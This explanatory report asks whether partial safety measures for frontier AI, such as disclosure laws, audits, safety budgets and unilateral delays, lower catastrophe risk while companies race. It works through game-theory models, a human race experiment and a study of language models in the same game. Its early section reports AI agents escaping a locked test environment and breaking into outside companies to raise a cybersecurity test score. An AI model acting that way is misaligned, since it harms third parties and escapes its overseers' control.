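# Do partial safety measures for frontier AI reduce risk while companies and countries compete?

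## What is a partial safety measure, and when is it only palliative?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in China. The group is small because entry is expensive. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

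Companies and governments have adopted many safety measures for these models, such as published safety policies, duties to disclose risks, outside audits, and short delays. None of these limits how fast the field as a whole advances, and people who take the dangers equally seriously disagree about what the measures achieve. Some think they make a catastrophe less likely. Others think the measures treat symptoms, or even make matters worse, while the companies go on racing.

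The debate is mainly about two kinds of catastrophe, misuse and loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines misuse as people deliberately using AI for harm, for instance to build biological weapons or attack computer networks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) defines loss of control as cases where people cannot reliably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The fear is that such a system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and existential when humanity could never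 recover.

Early in 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, and the UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system.

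A measure can help against one of these dangers without affecting the other. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop AI agents from breaking out of a test.

### The incentive to rush

Competition is a race when arriving earlier brings a reward, so that each developer gains by moving faster than it would if all slowed together. In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the option to buy time. The letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An Axios article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared this to the game in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

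This table shows how that can happen. Its form follows *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), but the numbers are invented. In each cell, the first number is what company A gets and the second is what company B gets. Higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **A rushes** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

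If B is careful, A gets 8 by being careful too and 10 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 4 by rushing. A does better by rushing in either case, and so does B. So both rush and get 4, although each would get 8 if both were careful. Trust alone does not help, because A would still gain 2 by rushing even if it were certain that B would be careful.

Real competition is less strict than this. Askell and colleagues point out that coming first may not be worth much in AI, since followers can build on the leader's research. Companies can also choose how cautious to be, and they have more reason to cooperate when they compete repeatedly than when they compete once. Askell and colleagues also consider the drug industry, where speed is also profitable but companies do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers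 make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Liability does not limit speed, so this is some evidence that measures short of a speed limit can work. The evidence is limited because drug approval also makes every competitor wait for trial results, which is closer to a common rule, meaning a limit on speed or risk that binds every competitor at once.

The table also covers only the two companies, though most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger that one developer's speed imposes on others and that the developer therefore ignores. Even when both companies in the table are careful, they may be less cautious than the public would choose.

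Companies cannot easily escape competitive pressure by signing a pact. Joint safety work among competitors invites antitrust scrutiny, which Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* may deter them even where the benefit is clear. Countries have no shared regulator to appeal to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

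### Kinds of partial measure

A partial safety measure is a commitment, rule or control that lowers some risk from frontier AI but does not limit how fast capability advances across all competitors. Most such measures are voluntary commitments, legal requirements or self-imposed delays.

Voluntary commitments are promises that no law requires. Many companies have a company safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards the company will apply at each level of capability or risk. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A newer commitment is to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors whose access inside a company is similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The White House Accord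 on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from the same month, advocated similar steps across the industry.

Legal requirements can cover disclosure, testing and audits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on disclosure. Laws of this kind require public safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Mowshowitz also notes that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that follows the same pattern, does not require companies to bring catastrophic risk below a set level. A company could comply fully and still build something very dangerous, as long as it described the danger.

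On November 30, 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, as WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is unilateral restraint, in which one developer slows down or accepts another disadvantage for the sake of safety when its rivals do not. Amodei called the six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the gap is so small, the delay also puts Anthropic at a significant disadvantage to its competitors.

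Amodei calls the wider aim "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier capability without stopping it. Pacing is a partial measure when one company does it alone, and would be a common rule if it bound all the competitors.

### Three verdicts

A partial measure may lower overall risk, counting all its side effects. It may be palliative, meaning it reduces harm within the race but leaves the incentive to race unchanged. Or it may raise overall risk.

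The payoff table shows how a measure can be only palliative. Suppose better security makes any accident less damaging to both companies, adding 1 point to each company's payoff in every cell. When both rush, each now gets 5 instead of 4, so both are better off. But rushing still beats caution by 2 points when the rival is careful and by 3 when the rival rushes, so both companies still rush.

A measure can therefore lower risk and still be palliative. The security improvement is an example if it makes a catastrophe less likely while the companies race exactly as they did before. "Palliative" describes a measure's effect on the incentive to race. As in medicine, it doesn't mean the measure is useless.

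A partial measure need not be palliative. Suppose instead that lawsuits and wary customers cut the reward for rushing alone from 10 to 7. A company that expects its rival to be careful now gets 8 by being careful too and 7 by rushing. One that expects its rival to rush will still rush, because it gets 4 by rushing and 1 by being careful. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, caution brings 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and rushing brings 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so caution is the better choice when *p* is above 75 percent. Audits that let each company check on the other could then lead both to be careful, even without a speed limit.

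A safety measure can raise risk in more than one way. Developers may respond to the reduced danger by moving faster, which cancels part of the safety gain. This is known as offsetting, and if the added speed raises risk by more than the measure lowered it, overall risk goes up. A safety strategy can also speed up the race directly. In what Amodei calls a race to the top, Anthropic stays at the frontier and adopts safety practices that rivals then feel pressure to copy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the strategy's record but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff because rivals copy the speed as well as the practices, and the practices are still far from adequate. The two agree on how the strategy works but disagree about the size of its effects, which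 can't be determined from the table.

### Compared with what?

The verdict on a measure also depends on whether we compare it with no measure at all, a binding common rule, or the stronger measure that it might lead to or displace. The same law can be better than one of these alternatives and worse than another.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 20 percent if legislators do nothing. A disclosure law would cut it to 18 percent. A strict common rule would cut it to 8 percent, with or without the disclosure law, but legislators might never pass one.

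The disclosure law lowers the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent, which is better than no measure. It falls well short of the common rule, which would lower the risk to 8 percent, but so would almost any partial measure. The 10-point difference is the avoidable risk that remains under the disclosure law. It is a reason to reject the law only if passing it makes the common rule less likely.

Suppose the chance of getting the common rule later is 40 percent if legislators pass nothing now. If they pass the disclosure law, they might feel that they have dealt with AI, and the chance might drop to 20 percent. Or the law might give them the information and staff to go further, raising the chance to 50 percent.

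| What legislators do now | Chance of the common rule later | Risk without the common rule | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass nothing | 40% | 20% | 15.2% |
| Pass the disclosure law, which displaces the common rule | 20% | 18% | 16.0% |
| Pass the disclosure law, which leads to the common rule | 50% | 18% | 13.0% |

The overall risk is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances. Without the disclosure law, it is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 20, or 15.2 percent. With the law, in the displacing case, it is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 18, or 16.0 percent. The law lowers the risk from 20 to 18 percent if there is no common rule, but it raises the overall risk because it halves the chance of getting one. If that chance stays above 28 percent with the law in place, the law is worth passing even if it does some displacing.

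Whether a partial measure is only palliative depends on how one law changes the odds of the next, which nobody can observe directly. In one case, though, the effect is visible in the text of a bill. The FRONTIER Act would permanently preempt state rules, meaning that it would prevent states from making their own. Whatever the bill itself achieves, states could then no longer pass a stronger measure.

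### The main camps

Incrementalists want to adopt imperfect measures now and improve them later. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) likens early company commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that its makers expect to revise. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) asks why people who believe in regulation so often oppose the targeted bill under consideration.

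Advocates of a halt or a binding limit argue that only a rule covering all the main competitors is enough. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years (Albergotti, *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*).

Other critics think safety rules burden innovation or protect incumbents. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies rather than the public, either because it is too weak or because it burdens their rivals.

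These camps often fail to address each other's arguments because they start from different comparisons. Salib compares a bill with the likely alternative of no bill. Kokotajlo's group compares the present course with a joint pause. Sacks disputes the initial estimate of risk. In his view, if the chance of catastrophe is already close to zero, a disclosure law can reduce it by almost nothing and brings only drawbacks.

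Many people belong to no single camp. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation that sets speed limits. The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety wrote some of the strongest partial measures in the country. In a joint statement in September 2026, they said that coordinated pacing of the frontier was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

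## Does competition make developers less careful?

In the payoff table, both companies rushed because the invented payoffs were higher for rushing. In more detailed models, the incentive to rush depends on features of the industry that policy could change, such as how many companies compete, how much they want to win, and what they know about one another.

### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model that later work on AI races still starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses how cautious to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's caution level, *s*, is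 also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one of the *n* teams considers cutting its caution, *s*, by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ from the cut. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stay at full caution if that number is above 1.

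With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a caution of 1/2 when there are two teams and 1/5 when there are five, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Adding teams raises the risk because each one wins less often, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

More competitors do not always add risk, though. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The effect depends on μ, which measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 percent when μ is 5.

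The most surprising result is that risk rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to reduce its caution until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to gamble on overtaking. The leader gives up more caution when its lead is narrower.

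All these percentages come from invented inputs, so only their direction matters. The teams also choose how cautious to be only once and cannot react to what a rival does next, which is important for the result about knowledge.

### More companies, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines companies racing to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each company must divide limited resources between speed and safety. The paper finds that if the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a calibrated model.

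When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they all race, even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how executives could sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions to build it.

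Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on the danger depends on how many companies are competing. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer because companies put some of those resources into safety work, so a cap on computing power could make AGI less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers, binding commitments, or a cautious government-backed project can help in some circumstances. These measures work by changing the incentive to race, so they would do more than treat the symptoms of competition, even though none of them limits every developer's speed.

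### Slowing down together

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what prevents such a pause.

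Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to the idea of pacing. Two companies choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and in institutions, rises at a steady rate *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both face some risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

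Whether the companies race depends on how the danger of racing compares with a lower cutoff of (1 − *g*)(α − β) and an upper cutoff of (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2 in an example, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.

| Danger of racing | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing. They cannot sustain permanent pacing. |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or pacing. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. |
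| Above 1 | Pacing. If one always raced, the other would gain by slowing for a while. |

So purely selfish companies will sometimes hold back without a regulator. But they count only their own lost profits, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. A danger the public would find intolerable could still be below the lower cutoff. The model also assumes that both companies know how large the danger is. In practice they would act on what they believe, and an executive who thinks the risk is tiny has no reason to hold back.

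Better safety can make pacing easier to sustain by raising the threshold faster, because developers then gain less by racing. But it can also make pacing harder to sustain by lowering the risk at any given distance above the threshold, which is one way the safety benefit can be offset.

Secrecy matters most in the middle range. AI companies have unreleased internal models, so a company could speed up for a while before its rival noticed. In the same example, with a constant danger of 0.9 above the threshold, each company gets 0.40 relative to its initial profit if both keep pacing. A company that speeds up gets 0.34 if its rival sees this at once and races too, but 0.42 if the rival never finds out. Pacing is therefore stable only if the rival detects cheating soon enough.

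For this reason, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help companies pace themselves by reporting on internal progress. This partial measure would change the incentive to race, at least when the danger is in the middle range. If the danger is below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness is enough to make companies pace themselves.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more knowledge increased the danger. But the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners and no later chance to respond. In a race that goes on for years, a company can make its restraint depend on its rival's, provided it knows whether the rival is keeping to the agreed pace. An audit that reveals this will often also reveal who is ahead, so in practice transparency could both support restraint and encourage companies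 to cut corners.

*Racing to Ruin* considers a race in which stopping is permanent and each company is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

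### Testing the race on people

These models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

The researchers put participants in pairs and asked each participant to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe simultaneously, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also paid more each round. It earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth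 £2, and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback after winning.

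From the second round on, people chose Unsafe an average of 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they were not. In the planned test of risk attitudes, people who had accepted riskier gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

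The lower level of caution in the 10 percent group is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group later, and it had a much larger share of South African participants than the other groups. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The payoffs help explain why the risk level mattered so little. In an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe at the maximum risk of 90 percent average about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, which is worth about 99 units. Because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize, players have a reason to edge ahead at every risk level.

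Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. The clearest was that players responded to each other. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the regression they had planned, which accounts for some pairs being riskier than others throughout.

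The evidence that falling behind makes players less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind was reversed. Position is also hard to separate from habit, since choosing Unsafe is what puts a player ahead. Falling behind and copying the rival were both better predictors of players' choices than risk attitudes, which predicted nothing, but the evidence for copying is stronger.

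### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI language models play two-player races in the same game. The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds: 17 percent of the time for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. The human average was 56 percent.

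The best predictor of a player's next move also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is close to what simple game theory predicts and unlike what people did.

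Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. Adding players did not steadily increase Unsafe play. This is weak evidence for or against Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, though, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

Instructions also had a large effect. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This shows that the models respond strongly to the description, but not that they have a settled attitude to risk. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for the seven models in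 the comparison.

### From the game to real companies

The experiment shows that ordinary people will keep taking large risks in a race even when they are not especially risk-seeking, and it suggests that one player's risky move encourages the next. It does not show that competition itself causes the risk-taking, because every participant had a rival and the same prize for winning, so there was no group without competition to compare with.

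The game also leaves out much of what makes frontier AI dangerous. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while most of the harm from a real catastrophe would fall on outsiders, which should make companies less careful than the players were. Other differences should make companies more careful. A company has a board, engineers who may object, regulators, and customers it hopes to keep for years, while the players were strangers competing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes. A game like this can test whether a mechanism is plausible, but it can't measure how much risk competition adds at OpenAI or Google.

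### Can markets reward caution?

Competition can also make companies more careful. A company that releases a product too early may face lawsuits, lose customers and damage its reputation. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may also hold back a risky system to learn from a competitor's experience with it. In its model, competition can lead to releases that are too early or too late, and early release is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar.

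In theory, liability can greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In the earlier race with five teams, where μ = 1 and *e* = 1, that risk was 80 percent. If a team that causes a disaster also has to pay a penalty of 1, equal to the value of winning, then winning is worth *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1, on average, while losing is still worth 0. Each bit of caution a team gives up now lowers its average payoff from winning by twice as much as before. Since a team wins one time in five, teams stop cutting caution at 2*s* − 1 = 2/5. Caution rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the risk of disaster falls from 80 to 30 percent, with the same prize and number of teams.

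Askell and colleagues' example of the drug industry offers some real-world support, although regulation is at work there too.

A penalty works only if the company expects to pay it. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no company left to sue. Its owners would lose only the business, however many other people were harmed. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model already take the risk of losing the business into account, and they still race when the danger to their profits is low enough.

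Customers also have trouble judging some risks. A business that buys an AI agent will notice if the agent deletes files or leaks data, and can switch to a competitor. But it can't easily tell whether the developer's next model, still in testing, might escape control or help someone build a weapon. So market pressure will probably improve everyday reliability far more than it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

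## How much of a safety gain survives when rivals respond?

Unlike liability, most partial measures make development less dangerous without changing the reward for speed. Their benefit depends on offsetting, which is how much of the safety gain developers undo by moving faster.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan uses a model of three competing companies to calculate how much of a safety gain rivals' responses could offset.

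### A race with a safety budget

At full speed, each company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research (training stronger models), 5 percent for safety research, and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, regardless of how the company divides it.

The race covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Because better AI speeds up research, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Gan places three quarters of the danger in that second half.

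The danger comes from models in use, for as long as they are used, and from training stronger ones, whose properties nobody yet knows. Both dangers grow with capability and shrink as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the 5 percent level cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three companies.

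Companies that slow down therefore know more when they reach each dangerous stage, but they also spend longer there. With Gan's baseline numbers, the added knowledge reduces risk more than the added time increases it.

Companies benefit from speed because arriving early makes them more likely, though not certain, to win commercial leadership. A company that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

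### When does a company stop slowing down?

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would strike if one had not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

Let *V* be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls when companies slow down enough to arrive one month later. In the baseline, *V* is large when companies are moving fast and small once they have slowed a lot.

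Suppose a common rule makes all the companies arrive a month later. Cumulative hazard falls by *V*. The cost is *r*, the monthly discount rate, because profits arrive a month later. No company loses ground to another, so the prize is irrelevant. The companies' joint profits are highest when they slow down until the benefit of another month equals its cost:

*V* = *r*

Now suppose one of *N* companies slows down by a month on its own. It reduces only its own part of the danger, so total hazard falls by just *V*/*N*. It still pays *r* for waiting, and it also becomes less likely to win. Let κ measure how much a month's head start matters. Starting from an even race, a month's delay cuts the company's chance of winning by a fraction κ(*N* − 1)/*N*. Let π be the prize's share of the industry's total value, with the rest going to the companies whoever wins. The delay then costs the company a fraction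 κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its expected value. It stops slowing down when

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for racing companies:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan's baseline has *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A month's delay reduces a racing company's value by 0.25 percent through waiting and 2.5 percent through lost chances, or 2.75 percent in total. Because the company counts only a third of the safety benefit, *V*, it accepts the delay only if *V* is at least three times that total, about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, a *V* of 0.25 percent is enough.

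| Who sets the pace | *V* at which they stop slowing | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, with a head start worth half as much (κ halved) | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| The same, with a prize that ignores speed (κ = 0) | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

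Research continues even at a 0.06 percent share of computing power, because the companies' total grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, and by the end 0.06 percent of it is more than everything they had at the start. The 6 percent figure depends on delaying arrival more than four years beyond the racing date. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best it could achieve is 47 percent.

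Halving the value of a head start does nearly as well, at 49 percent. A measure that made it easier for customers to switch to a later model, for example, could halve that value. Such a measure would not be palliative, even though it would not limit anyone's speed.

### Testing partial measures

A rule might instead require every company to spend more of its computing power on safety. In Gan's model, raising the share from 5 to 25 percent makes safety knowledge build up about 1.6 times as fast. The gain is less than fivefold because Gan assumes that half of the learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns. The companies respond by raising research from 50 to 75 percent, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 53.6 percent.

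Companies also speed up if each unit of safety research becomes more productive, perhaps because audits direct it to the right problems.

| Measure | Research share after companies respond | Risk if they had stayed at 50% | Risk after they respond | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Safety share of 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 26% |
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 61.3% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
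| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 78.1% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% |

(The risks at an unchanged pace in the first two rows come from putting the higher safety shares into the model's equations. Gan reports the other risks.)

In every row, between two thirds and three quarters of the safety gain survives. A 25 percent safety share raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 46 percent, a large improvement for a measure that does nothing about the race. The remaining 54 percent risk is fairly close to the 47 percent risk under a common rule limited to a year's delay, but far above the 4.1 percent risk when the same safety share is combined with an unlimited common rule.

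The companies speed up because, once they know more about safety, another month of delay removes less danger. They also race faster, at the maximum 95 percent, if safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, because they then learn too little by waiting to justify the delay. So a company that speeds up after a safety breakthrough isn't necessarily complacent. It may have judged that more delay would reduce the danger too little to be worthwhile, and a company that speeds up after a safety failure may have judged the same.

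Companies would offset some of the safety gain even without competition. When safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive, companies under a common rule raise their research share from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, but their risk still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

Unilateral restraint reduces risk less than the larger safety budget does. If one of the three companies slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction achieved by a common rule at the same pace. If the rivals had ignored the slowdown, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the restrained company no longer adding much danger itself.

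The rivals could also respond the other way. When restraint is slight, they slow down if the prize is large compared with what companies keep regardless of who wins, and speed up if the prize is comparatively small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so the direction of the rivals' response is much less certain than the general result that one company can't achieve what three can.

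### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Gan concludes that the Accord can lower risk but will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. If the audits led to better safety work, companies would race somewhat faster. Writing the same commitments into law would make them binding but would not limit speed.

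This verdict follows from the model's assumption that the Accord affects only safety effort. Each company in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole takeoff and can't change it after learning what a rival is doing. Audits therefore can't support mutual restraint by revealing a rival's progress, as embedded evaluators could in Fudenberg and Koh's work. Gan notes that the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, which would limit this benefit in practice. Gan also doesn't model how well the audits would work.

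In the model, complete openness is a stronger measure than auditing. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real open-source releases are much less open, because they come late and leave some research private. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits.

### How much depends on the inputs?

Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate. The AI Futures Project judged the danger to be 75 percent under racing and 40 percent under strict regulation, and Gan uses the 40 percent figure to work out how productive safety research is. Gan also assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, and chooses the κ that makes them stop at half. The 8.3 percent is therefore the competitive pressure that would explain this assumed behavior if the rest of the model were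 right, not a measurement of the pressure at real companies.

Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent danger at full speed, instead of the baseline 75 percent. Racing companies then stop at a *V* of 1.7 percent instead of 8.3, and a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The excess risk comes from the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. Averaged over the two orders in which these can be removed, the contest's share falls from 65 percent to 44 percent, so making companies bear the cost of the danger they create becomes more important relative to weakening the prize. The offsetting percentages in the table all come from the 75 percent case.

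The calibration fails when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. Each month of a short takeoff is so dangerous that companies can avoid a lot of risk by getting through it faster, and no value of κ makes them settle at 50 percent research. This is a serious limitation, because the median forecasts of takeoff length that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project run from 9 to 18 months. If κ keeps its baseline value instead, companies facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put all their computing power outside the safety budget into research, so they could not respond to better safety by speeding up. A larger required safety budget would slow them down by taking computing power away from research.

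Companies would probably speed up less than the model predicts. When the modeled companies put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into research, they have none left for customers. They accept this because the model doesn't count income from customers during the takeoff. A real company that needs revenue has less room to speed up.

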